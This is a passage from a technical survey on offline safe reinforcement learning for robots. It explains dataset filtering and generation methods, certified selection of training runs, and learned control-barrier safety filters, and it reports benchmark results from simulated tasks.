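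Even the average for a single task can combine safe and unsafe policies. O3SRL's cost on DroneRun at a budget of 5 averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so these figures imply that one run had about twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none. FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2, a navigation task with a budget of 10, averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which implies a similar split. Both tasks count as safe in the published tables, but an engineer who trained only one policy would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting an unsafe one.

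## Selecting and reshaping the training data

Engineers can also change the dataset rather than the learning algorithm. They can discard some whole runs, give individual steps more or less weight, or use a model of the recorded runs to generate new ones.

Filtering out an unsafe run of the Point robot also removes any fast route to the goal that the run contains. Reweighting keeps the run but reduces the influence of the steps that look dangerous. A generator might produce a similar run that goes around the hazard, if other recordings show such detours. Unlike influence scores, these three methods do not require a trained policy whose failures an engineer can trace.

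### Learning from good and bad runs

BC-Safe treats all runs within the budget alike and discards the others. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) introduces TraC, which uses both groups and also takes reward into account. The same team later developed PreSa.

1. **Sort the runs.** Runs within the budget count as desirable if their reward is among the highest. Those with the lowest rewards count as undesirable, along with every run over the budget. The engineer chooses the two percentages.
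2. **Weight them.** A desirable run has a weight between 0.5 and 1 that rises with its reward. If rewards in the dataset range from 0 to 30, a desirable run with a reward of 20 has a weight of 0.83. Every run over the budget has a weight of 1, whatever its reward.
3. **Train the policy as a classifier.** TraC scores a run as PreSa scores a clip, by how much more likely the new policy is than a behaviour clone to take the recorded actions. The function $\sigma(\psi)=1/(1+e^{-\psi})$ turns the score $\psi$ into a probability that the run is desirable. Training raises this probability for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones.

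The function $\sigma$ keeps training stable. The logarithm of an action's probability has no lower limit, so an algorithm that minimised it for bad actions could keep lowering it forever. TraC pushes down the probability of an undesirable run with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, which starts at 0.5, when the policy still equals the clone, and drops to 0.05 by the time the score $\psi$ reaches −3.

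On the 38 DSRL tasks, TraC had a higher average reward than BC-Safe in every simulator. The difference was largest in the driving simulator, where TraC averaged 0.53 and BC-Safe 0.18 at about the same cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, TraC had a higher reward (0.40 compared with 0.34) but also a higher average normalised cost (0.92 compared with 0.75). TraC stayed within the cost limit on every task in the other two simulators.

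For three tasks, Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on only the desirable runs or only the undesirable ones. Training on undesirable runs alone usually led to very low reward, and on AntCircle to very high cost, because those runs show what to avoid but not what to do instead. Training on desirable runs alone worked fairly well, but training on both groups worked best.

When the team skipped training the starting clone, average reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and normalised cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. The clone learns from the whole dataset, including the unsafe runs, so TraC depends on more than its selection of good examples.

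### Generating safer runs with a diffusion model

A filter can keep good runs only if the dataset contains some, and tempting datasets like those in the DSRL experiment contain few that are both safe and fast. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) also describes the opposite case, in which a conservative dataset contains runs with low costs but also low rewards. An algorithm that stays close to such data gives up reward.

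The team first tried weighting whole runs by their total reward and cost. This worked when the data covered the full range of outcomes, but not on tempting data, because reweighting cannot add missing runs.

Their method, OASIS, therefore generates new data with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise added to real examples. It can then turn pure noise into a new example in several steps.

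1. **Train the generator.** It learns from short sequences of recorded states, together with each sequence's total reward and cost. During training, OASIS sometimes hides these totals, so the generator learns to work with and without them.
2. **Request safe behaviour.** OASIS takes a recorded state, fills the following states with noise and requests a high reward and a cost within the budget. The generator then removes the noise.
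3. **Fill in the rest.** One network infers which action leads from each generated state to the next. Two others estimate the reward and cost of each step.
4. **Train the policy.** BCQ-Lag learns from the generated data.

In the second step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the request $y$ and once without it. It then combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\epsilon_{y}-\epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

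The larger the weight $w$, the more strongly the request influences the result.

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on tempting versions of six datasets, using a budget of 20. The table compares BCQ-Lag trained on the recorded data with the same method trained on data from OASIS. Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost. The rewards cannot be compared with DSRL's usual scores because the team normalised them differently.

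| Task | Recorded data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51, 1.96 | 0.28, 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96, 2.31 | 0.85, 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76, 5.19 | 0.13, 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76, 2.62 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79, 3.25 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88, 3.90 | 0.60, 0.25 |

The same learner went from exceeding the limit on every task to meeting it on every task. It lost little reward on BallCircle and CarCircle but most of its reward on DroneRun. A simpler generator's output depended little on the requested reward and cost, and policies trained on its data met the limit only on CarRun. FISOR, trained on the recorded data, met the limit on five tasks but earned less reward than OASIS on four of them.

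On BallCircle, OASIS still produced a good policy when the generated dataset was less than 2% of the full size. That figure excludes the recordings used to train the generator, so it doesn't mean that 2% of the recordings would be enough.

Generated costs are also estimates. If the cost network underestimates the danger of a narrow passage, the new dataset can contain dangerous runs that look safe. Yao and colleagues prove that the final policy can exceed the budget by at most the sum of several modelling errors multiplied by $2C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step. With $C_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 200, so errors that add up to 0.05 allow an excess of 10. The proof assumes that some request makes the generated states closely match those of the best safe policy. This may not hold if the recordings contain no pieces that could form a safe route.

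### Certifying a selection of runs

BC-Safe requires a label for each run showing whether it stayed within the budget. *Certified Safety Curation*, a preprint from September 2026, describes a way to select runs with far fewer labels and to test the selection before training.

1. **Learn a score from clip comparisons.** A labeller sees pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns a value $V(s)$ for each state. In each pair, training raises the probability $\sigma\big(\sum V(s^{+})-\sum V(s^{-})\big)$, where $s^{+}$ are the states in the safer clip and $s^{-}$ those in the other.
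2. **Rank the runs.** A run's score is the average value of its states. The values of single states are unreliable, but much of the error cancels out over hundreds of steps.
3. **Collect 200 verdicts.** The labeller judges 200 randomly chosen runs and says only whether each one exceeded the budget.
4. **Test selections in a fixed order.** The procedure starts with the top 15% of runs and moves on to larger selections, up to the top 70%. It tests whether more than 25% of the runs in a selection are unsafe. It stops at the first selection that fails the test and certifies the last one that passed.
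5. **Clone the selection or refuse a certificate.** If the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate and returns a small, cautious selection marked as uncertified. Behaviour cloning then trains on whichever selection results.

Once the procedure has issued a certificate, the engineer may also keep only the half of the selected data with the highest rewards. Doing this without a certificate is risky. On the Hopper task, where the procedure issues no certificate, it raised the policy's average cost to 82, against a budget of 20.

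### A small example of the test

Suppose a selection contains 20 runs, and 8 of them happen to be among those the labeller judged. All 8 were within the budget. The target of 25% allows up to 5 unsafe runs, so the test considers the mildest case that misses the target, with 6 unsafe runs and 14 safe ones. In that case, the chance of drawing 8 safe runs is

$$\frac{\binom{14}{8}}{\binom{20}{8}}=\frac{3{,}003}{125{,}970}\approx 2.4\%.$$

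Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ runs from $a$. A selection passes if this chance is 10% or less, so this one passes. If one of the 8 runs had been unsafe, the selection would fail, because the chance of drawing at most one unsafe run is about 19%. This is called a hypergeometric test, and it is exact because it counts the possible draws from a finite set instead of approximating.

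In a dataset of 2,000 runs, the top 15% contains 300 runs, and about 30 of the 200 verdicts apply to them. With exactly 30 verdicts, the selection passes if at most 4 of the 30 runs (13%) are unsafe, so the share of unsafe runs in the sample must be well below the target. If 15% of the 300 runs are actually unsafe, the selection meets the target but passes only about 52% of the time.

### What the certificate guarantees

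The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe runs, even when it tests several selections. To make this mistake, it would have to pass the first such selection in the testing order, which happens at most 10% of the time.

A poor score makes refusals more likely but doesn't weaken the guarantee. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the clip comparisons, false certificates still occurred in no more than 10% of draws. The verdicts, however, must be correct, because if a labeller overlooks one kind of violation, the test will count runs with that violation as safe.

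The 10% limit also applies to all draws of 200 runs, including those that end in refusal, so the share of certificates that are wrong can exceed 10%. On the Ant task, 6,000 simulated draws produced only 25 certificates, all of them wrong. On PointGoal1, about two thirds of draws produced a certificate, and 7% of these certificates were wrong. An engineer should therefore be suspicious of a certificate when draws from the dataset rarely produce one.

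The guarantee limits the unsafe share of the training set but doesn't directly limit the policy's cost. Other learners can train on the same certified selection, but bounding a policy's cost requires test runs, which the researchers did separately.

### Results on fifteen tasks

The researchers tested the procedure on fifteen DSRL tasks, with a budget of 20 for the five speed-limit tasks and 25 for the ten navigation tasks. The table compares the procedure with other ways of choosing runs to clone. The reward-based and random selections each contain as many runs as there are truly safe runs in the dataset.

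| Runs used for cloning | Safety labels needed | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safety curation | Clip comparisons and 200 verdicts | 12 of 15 |
| All runs within the budget (BC-Safe) | A verdict on every run | 12 of 15 |
| Runs chosen by a classifier trained on 200 verdicts | 200 verdicts | 11 of 15 |
| Runs with the lowest rewards | None | 8 of 15 |
| All runs | None | 2 of 15 |
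| Random runs | None | 1 of 15 |
| Runs with the highest rewards | None | 0 of 15 |

Random selection shows that smaller datasets alone don't make policies safer. Selecting for high reward was even worse, because fast runs in these datasets are often dangerous. Selecting for low reward seems safe on more than half the tasks, but the resulting policies had average costs between 48 and 189 on four of the five speed-limit tasks.

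The procedure issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks. All four policies trained on certified selections stayed within the budget, but so did eight trained on uncertified ones. One reason the procedure didn't certify those eight selections is that a run with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 counts as fully unsafe, although a policy cloned from such runs may stay within the budget. With a looser target of 40% unsafe runs, the procedure issued certificates on eight of the nine tasks that the researchers studied most closely.

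The clip comparisons made the policies only slightly safer, as the classifier trained on verdicts alone met the budget on one fewer task. Their main advantage is that they leave all 200 verdicts for the test. Verdicts used to train a classifier can't provide an independent check of its selection.

Like other cautious methods, the procedure improved safety but lowered reward. On PointGoal1, cloning all the data gave an average cost of 37 and a reward of 17.5, while the procedure gave an average cost of 9 and a reward of 7.2. On PointButton1, the procedure's reward was about zero.

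These results come from a single preprint on simulated tasks. The simulator's cost function supplied every comparison and verdict, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human labellers.

### Why reweighting single steps often failed

On nine of the tasks, the researchers also tried reweighting individual steps. They trained a clone on all the steps, using the exponential advantage weights that many earlier methods use, and calculated the advantages from the learned score.

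One experiment tested whether an inaccurate score caused the poor results by replacing the learned score with exact costs from the simulator. The policies exceeded the budget on seven of the nine tasks when the score was the exact cost of each step, and on eight when it was the exact discounted future cost. On HalfCheetah, their average costs were 235 and 297 respectively, compared with 106 for a policy cloned from the unweighted data.

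An example from the preprint helps explain why. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor and can take a safe or a risky action at each step. In one run out of five, every action is safe. In the other runs, each action has a 70% chance of being safe. So $0.2+0.8\times0.7=76\%$ of the recorded actions at each step are safe.

The policy knows only its position in the corridor, so it can't copy the careful runs without also copying some actions from the others. A plain clone avoids all risky actions over ten steps with a probability of $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones, the chance of a safe action at each step rises to

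$$\frac{0.76\times 20}{0.76\times 20+0.24}\approx 98.4\%.$$

The clone then gets through ten steps safely about 85% of the time, but its chance of doing so for 1,000 steps is less than one in a million. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, safe actions would have to count about 3,000 times as much. Keeping only the runs without risky actions works for any number of steps, because the clone has no risky actions left to copy.

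In a real task, the state contains more than the robot's position in a corridor, so reweighting can sometimes work. On PointGoal1, reweighting with strongly differing weights reached an average cost of 16.4 and a reward of 10.8. Cloning the selected runs was safer, with a cost of 8.8, but earned a reward of only 7.5.

Reweighting with the learned score also did better than reweighting with exact costs and met the budget on seven of the nine tasks. The learned score falls as a violation approaches, while the cost of a single step gives no such early warning. However, some of these policies did very little. On Hopper, the reward was 76, compared with 998 for the full selection procedure.

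Keeping short clips instead of whole runs didn't work well either. Clones of clips that were truly safe met the budget on only two of the fifteen tasks. The researchers think that cutting runs into pieces breaks up manoeuvres that avoid danger over many steps. The method may also fail because a safe clip can end with the robot heading straight for a hazard.

### When clean data still produce an unsafe policy

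On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, clones exceeded the cost budget of 25 even when perfect labels were used to select only safe runs for training. Their average costs were 32.9 and 44.2. This may be partly because many safe runs are only just within the budget, so small copying errors can push the policy over it. A better selection rule can't add the safer examples that such a dataset lacks. The procedure never issued a certificate for either task.

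On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the target of 25%, but the clone's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Unlike the four certified selections, this one was an uncertified fallback, but a certificate wouldn't have made the clone safer because the training data would have been the same.

A larger selection with the same score produced a Swimmer clone with an average cost of 14.6, so the cautious fallback may have discarded runs that the clone needed. Chance also affected the result, because costs varied widely between the five training runs. The clone of all truly safe Swimmer runs also exceeded the budget, with an average cost of 36.8.

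Selecting low-reward runs on HalfCheetah had a similar problem. The selected runs had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the whole dataset, but a clone trained on them had an average cost of 109. The researchers suggest that low-reward runs are too inconsistent for a clone to reproduce.

Selections with a smaller unsafe share still generally produced clones with lower cost. Across 235 pairs of selections and clones, differences in the unsafe share explained about 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. The rest depended on factors such as which runs remained and how well the clone learned from them.

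Filtering can also make a policy safe but much worse at its task. In a further test on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a budget of 10, the procedure met the budget every time. But on DroneRun, the reward fell from 383 for a clone of all the data to 160 for BC-Safe and 42 for the new procedure. Neither the score nor the certificate reflects this loss, so engineers need to check a policy's reward as well as its cost.

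## Safety filters learned from data

Even a policy trained on carefully selected runs can propose a dangerous action. A **safety filter** checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that fails the check, usually with the closest action that passes.

To build a filter, engineers need to know which states are dangerous and how actions change the state. If they learn either from recordings, gaps in the data affect the filter as well as the policy.

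### A robot braking for a wall

Many filters use a **control barrier function** $B$, which gives each state a number. The safe set contains the states where $B(s)\ge 0$. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a$, so the action has a linear effect. Then $B$ is valid if every state in the region of interest has at least one permitted action with

$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big)+\alpha B(s)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

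The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, $B$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the set and always satisfies the inequality never leaves it. Feasibility methods such as FISOR use a similar boundary during policy training, whereas a filter applies it at run time by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step:

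$$\min_a\ \|a-a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2\quad\text{while satisfying the inequality.}$$

Suppose the robot from the earlier wall example can brake or speed up by 1 m/s every second. At speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall, it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so $B=d-v^2/2$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. This distance changes at the rate $-v-va$, where $a$ is the acceleration. With $\alpha=1$, the inequality becomes $a\le B/v-1$. The table shows what happens at 1 m/s if the policy always proposes an acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

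| Distance to wall | $B$ | Highest acceleration that passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | The robot accelerates as proposed |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | −0.9 | The filter makes it brake at 0.9 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 | The filter makes it brake at full strength |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | −1.1 | No available action passes |

The distance to the wall would not work as a barrier on its own, because it changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the current acceleration. At 0.6 m the left side of the inequality would be −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 for every action, even though braking could still prevent a crash.

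The filter also depends on an accurate model of the brakes. If the brakes can slow the robot by only 0.8 m/s every second, it needs 0.625 m to stop from 1 m/s. The filter would still classify that speed as safe at 0.6 m from the wall, and the robot would hit the wall.

### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

It is difficult to derive a barrier by hand for most robots. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learn one from safe runs alone. They assume that engineers have a model of the system and know limits on both the model's error and the error in estimating the state from measurements such as camera images.

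Their method subtracts a safety margin from the left side of the inequality:

$$\|\nabla B(s)\|\,\big(\Delta_f+\Delta_g\|a\|\big),$$

where $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ are the largest possible errors in $f$ and $g$. If the engineers in the braking example know that the brakes may be up to 0.2 weaker or stronger than modelled, the left side at 0.6 m is at most about −0.18, even with full braking. The check now fails, which correctly shows that stopping in time isn't guaranteed.

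The learned function must meet three kinds of condition, each with a margin.

- At recorded states, $B$ must be at least $m_1$.
- At sample points in a thin layer around the recorded region, $B$ must be at most $-m_2$. A computer can generate these points, so nobody has to record a violation.
- At each recorded state, the expert's action must satisfy the inequality with at least $m_3$ to spare.

These conditions apply only at individual points. To extend them to the space in between, the proof uses a **Lipschitz constant** $L$, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If every point $s$ in the layer is within $\epsilon$ of a sample $s_i$, then

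$$B(s)\ \le\ B(s_i)+L\epsilon\ \le\ -m_2+L\epsilon ,$$

which is negative if $\epsilon<m_2/L$. The same reasoning shows that $B$ is positive around the recorded states. It also shows that an expert's action still satisfies the inequality a short distance from where the expert used it.

For a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, Lindemann and colleagues set $m_1$ and $m_2$ to 0.05 and $m_3$ to 0.01. If the relevant Lipschitz constants were all 1 and the measurements were exact, samples within 0.05 units would be enough to fix the sign of $B$, but checking the inequality would require samples within 0.01 units. A steeper function would need denser samples.

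Because $B$ is smooth, it can't jump from $m_1$ to $-m_2$, so the method drops the first condition for recorded states in a buffer near the edge. With both margins at 0.05 and $L=1$, the buffer is 0.1 units wide, and the method can't guarantee that the learned safe set includes all of it.

Generating a layer around an irregular cloud of data is awkward, so Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel as unsafe the recorded states that are among the nearest neighbours of few other states. In the driving task, they relabelled 40% of the recorded safe states this way. They also advise recording demonstrations of moving away from danger, because such actions satisfy the inequality by a wider margin.

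The guarantee holds only if the learned function meets every condition, and Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in practice. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is also computationally hard, and simple upper bounds are often far too high. Proving that a neural barrier is valid everywhere is a separate task for formal verification.

### Why dense sampling stops working

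A grid with ten sample points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and one million in six. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64. The Point robot's state has 60 numbers, so ten points per axis would require $10^{60}$ samples, whereas its DSRL dataset contains about two million steps.

A barrier only has to cover states that the robot can reach. The Point robot's sensor readings all depend on its position, its motion and a few objects, so the reachable states fill only a tiny part of the 60-dimensional space. But even this part can be too large to sample densely.

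Sparse data shrink the region covered by the proof by Lindemann and colleagues, but the proof remains valid. If it covers only points within 5 cm of a recorded state, two parallel runs more than 10 cm apart leave an uncovered strip between them. The method excludes that strip from the safe set, even if the floor there is empty.

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, try to make better use of sparse labels. When a recorded run ends in a crash, they label the crash as unsafe and leave the nine steps before it unlabelled. During training, they label one of these states safe only if an action leads to a next state that looks both safe and familiar. They use two classifiers to assess familiarity and treat a state as unfamiliar if the classifiers disagree. They don't have to guess when the crash became unavoidable, but they do need a model that predicts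 the next state.

### Lowering the barrier in unfamiliar states

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a neural barrier on states labelled safe or unsafe, using a dynamics model also learned from the data. Such a barrier can be too high in states that the data don't cover. The filter makes this error more likely, because replacing the policy's actions takes the robot to new states.

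Their **conservative barrier function** therefore has an extra penalty. From each recorded safe state, the method samples random actions and predicts where they lead. It then adds

$$\tau\,\ln\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(B(s'_v)/\tau\big)$$

to the training loss, where $s'_v$ is the predicted state after action $v$ and $\tau$ is a constant. This expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so training mainly lowers the highest values. If three random actions lead to states with values of 2, 0 and −1, and $\tau=1$, about 84% of the downward pressure falls on the first state. Where recorded safe states are close by, the ordinary training terms push the value back up. In unfamiliar states nothing opposes the penalty.

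Tabbara and Sibai compared this filter with the same barrier without the penalty and with iDBF. iDBF is an earlier method that treats a state as unsafe if reaching it takes an action that is unlikely under a behaviour clone. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of runs with a collision, and the other rows give the normalised cost.

| Task and policy | No filter | Plain barrier | Conservative barrier | iDBF |
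|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation, clone | 21.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation from images, clone | 36% | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| Swimmer, clone | 2.26 | 5.05 | 0.94 | 3.80 |
| Swimmer, BCQ-Lag | 2.82 | 4.69 | 1.40 | 9.38 |
| Hopper, BCQ-Lag | 3.09 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 3.82 |

A poorly trained filter can make a policy less safe, as the plain barrier and iDBF did on Swimmer. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filtered robot strays further from the training data on Swimmer than on Hopper. Of the ten combinations of policy and task (five policies on each task), eight stayed within the cost limit with the conservative barrier, compared with six without a filter.

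The image task used only 50 test runs, so zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. The filter also reduced the clone's success rate on that task from 98% to 86%. On Swimmer, an unfiltered clone trained only on safe runs had a cost of 0.12 and earned slightly more reward than the filtered clone trained on all runs. Selecting the training data was therefore more effective here than filtering the actions.

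### Learning the barrier from recorded actions only

The penalty in a conservative barrier uses a learned model to predict where random actions lead, and such a model is least reliable for actions missing from the data. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the barrier without a model.

V-OCBF starts from a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the robot's radius. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $B(s)$ towards

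$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,B(s')\}.$$

This is like PROCO's update for hazard estimates with the signs reversed, except that it uses only the recorded next state.

A safety filter must estimate whether braking works in a given state. If half the drivers in that state brake and half crash, an ordinary average would describe typical driving instead. V-OCBF therefore uses an **expectile loss**, which gives more weight to the better recorded outcomes. If $y$ is the target minus the current estimate, the loss is $\rho\,y^2$ when $y$ is positive and $(1-\rho)\,y^2$ when it is negative, where $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 1.

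Suppose braking leads to a value of 1 and crashing to −1. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the average is 0, but the estimate with $\rho=0.9$ is 0.8. If only 5% of drivers brake, the estimate is about −0.36, so V-OCBF, like MoViL, can classify a state as unsafe when it was still safe. When outcomes are random, a high $\rho$ also gives extra weight to good outcomes that were due to luck.

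Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with 500 test runs and five random seeds.

| Method | Runs without a violation | Reward | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 48.9% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
| Clone with plain barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| Clone with conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| Clone with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

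The safe regions differ in volume by less than two percentage points on this task, although Tayal and colleagues criticise conservative barriers for greatly underestimating the safe region. Violation rates differ more, at 6.4% of runs compared with 1.7%. V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates on five Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks.

iDBF reached 92.9% here, much closer to the other filters than in the study by Tabbara and Sibai. There, it let the clone reach its goal in only 9.6% of 2D navigation runs. Rankings of learned filters therefore seem to depend heavily on the task and the settings.

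### What each method assumes about the dynamics

V-OCBF still needs a model, because solving the quadratic program requires predicting how each action would change $B$. It learns this model and uses it only at run time.

| Method | Model used in training | Model used at run time | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | Model with known error limits | The same model and limits | Safe runs |
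| Conservative barrier | Given or learned model | The same model | States labelled safe or unsafe |
| V-OCBF | None | Learned model, error unknown | A function that is negative in failure states |

In another test on the obstacle task, Tayal and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics at run time. The share of runs with a violation fell from 1.7% to 0.5%, though they describe the two results as close. When they instead trained a barrier using the learned model, 5.4% of runs had a violation. This supports their decision to keep the model out of training, at least on this task.

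However, V-OCBF's protection against unfamiliar actions applies only during training. At run time, the quadratic program can choose any permitted action, including one never recorded in that state. In that case, the learned model has to extrapolate, and the barrier may have to as well in the next state. Tayal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe for one step at a time if the barrier and the model's derivatives are exact, but learned ones are not exact. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee.

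### Collecting data through the filter

The gaps in a safety filter learned from a fixed dataset are permanent. If the robot can keep collecting data, the filter determines which gaps the new data fill. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that builds on this relationship.

1. **Learn a model.** Several neural networks learn from some initial data to predict the next state. If their combined prediction is too uncertain, the method marks that state-action pair as uncertain.
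2. **Train the filter in simulation.** The filter earns 1 for each simulated step that is both safe and certain. Leaving this region ends the run with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.
3. **Train the policy in the real environment.** The filter corrects the policy's actions, and the robot records what happens.
4. **Repeat.** The new data improve the model, so the certain region grows and the next filter can permit more.

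This filter outputs a boundary between permitted and blocked actions instead of calculating a barrier. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, one output might permit only actions of at least 0.5, and another might permit everything above −0.8. Training penalises restrictive outputs because a filter that blocks almost everything would otherwise score as well as a less restrictive one.

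In a pole-balancing task, the initial data lay far from the goal, but the region of certainty expanded until the policy could reach the goal, with at most one failure during training. On this task and a walking task with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. A method that ignored safety earned more reward on both tasks.

The certain region grew less on the walking task, and performance soon levelled off. Eisele and colleagues list inefficient expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation of their method. The networks could also agree on a wrong prediction, and the filter would then treat a dangerous action as certain and safe.

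New data can shrink a safe set as well as enlarge it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained a planner whose learned safe set limited where a robot could explore. The robot never learned to reach the goal with fewer than 125 demonstrations on a simple navigation task, or with fewer than 50 on a task with a narrow pipe. On a third task, where it controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, it failed with every number of demonstrations tested.

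The first policies often missed the goal. Training on these failed attempts shrank the safe set until the robot stayed at its starting point, where it collected no data that could enlarge the set again. Quessy and colleagues therefore discard the latest 25 runs if their return is too low, a rule they call optimistic forgetting. With this rule, 25 demonstrations were enough for the simple task and 125 for the acceleration task. But the discarded runs may include evidence of danger, so the rule could be risky outside a simulator.

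The variety of the demonstrations mattered as well as their quantity. Quessy and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from hand-written controllers with 200 more varied ones from an exploration algorithm. The robot learned faster from the hand-written controllers, but the varied demonstrations led to a larger safe set after 50 further episodes. The researchers conclude that variety makes exploration safer, although their main comparison reports returns and maps of the safe set, not numbers of violations.

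### Blocking harmless actions or trusting weak estimates

A filter can mistakenly block a harmless action, which reduces reward, or permit a dangerous one because it relies on an estimate based on little data. A stricter threshold permits fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose harmless actions have a true safety score of 1 and dangerous ones a score of −1, and the filter's estimates have normally distributed errors.

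| Standard deviation of the error | Score needed to pass | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold cuts the share of dangerous actions that the filter lets through to one-seventh, but the filter then blocks half of the harmless ones. Halving the filter's error makes both kinds of mistake less frequent, so better data help more than a stricter filter.

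An early experiment showed that the choice of training states can shift this balance too. In *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) learned a safe region for a simulated three-link pendulum. When the pendulum seemed about to leave the region, a backup controller tried to bring it upright. The team trained the region on 1,000 simulated states, drawn evenly from the whole state space, from a distribution fitted to typical movements, or half from each.

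When two of the links were 10% heavier than in the simulation that produced the training data, the backup controller succeeded in 80.8% of its interventions after training on typical movements, 91.0% after training on the mixture and 99.7% after training on evenly spread states. Evenly spread states include many unsafe ones, so the learned region was smaller and the backup controller stepped in earlier, when recovery was easier. It also stepped in more readily, but it would need 64 times as many interventions to fail as many times as it did after training on typical movements.

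The policy trained with evenly spread states earned the lowest final reward, because the filter restricted its learning too much. The other two datasets led to satisfactory policies. The dataset of typical movements gave the least reliable filter, and recordings from a working machine resemble that dataset. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger share of evenly spread states when failures would be serious, and a larger share of typical movements when the model is accurate or failures matter less.

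## How model architecture changes the effect of the data

Two policies trained on the same recordings can behave differently because their networks receive different inputs and produce different kinds of output. Suppose half of the Point robot's runs steer left around a hazard and half steer right. A network that learns to predict one action by minimising squared error outputs their average, which takes the robot straight into the hazard. A network that can represent both choices picks left or right.

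| Policy | What it learns from | What it receives at run time | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | Single states and the actions taken there | The current state | One action, often an average |
| Sequence model | Stretches of a run, labelled with the reward and cost still to come | Recent steps and a requested reward and cost | The next action |
| Diffusion planner | Stretches of a run with noise added | The current state, random noise and often a cost limit | Several steps at once |

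Sequence models are usually transformers, networks that can relate any item in their input to any other. They can still average two routes if they predict a single action or a single bell curve around one, as the safe versions described by Su and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues do. Memory helps only after the robot has started to turn, because its earlier actions then show which route it is on.

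Diffusion models can represent both routes, but they don't supply information about danger that is missing from the training data. FISOR, which generates actions by diffusion, was far from safe after training on data without violations.

### Memory and requests in a simple corridor

The corridor example from the certified-curation study helps separate sequence models' memory of earlier steps from their use of requests. In that example, one run in five is entirely safe, and each action in the other runs has a 70% chance of being safe.

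A clone whose only input is its position in the corridor completes ten steps safely about 6% of the time. A policy whose input includes all its earlier actions can do better, because a long series of safe actions is a sign of a careful run. If it imitates the recorded runs perfectly, it stays safe for ten steps with a probability of $0.2+0.8\times0.7^{10}$, or about 22%. Over 1,000 steps, its probability of staying safe is still 20%, while the clone's is practically zero.

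Requesting a particular total cost from the policy has a larger effect. Suppose each recorded step is labelled with the total cost from that step to the end of the run, and the policy is trained with this label as an input. Every step labelled 0 has a safe action, so the policy always acts safely when the requested cost is 0. This does not require memory, so a feed-forward network with the extra input would do just as well.

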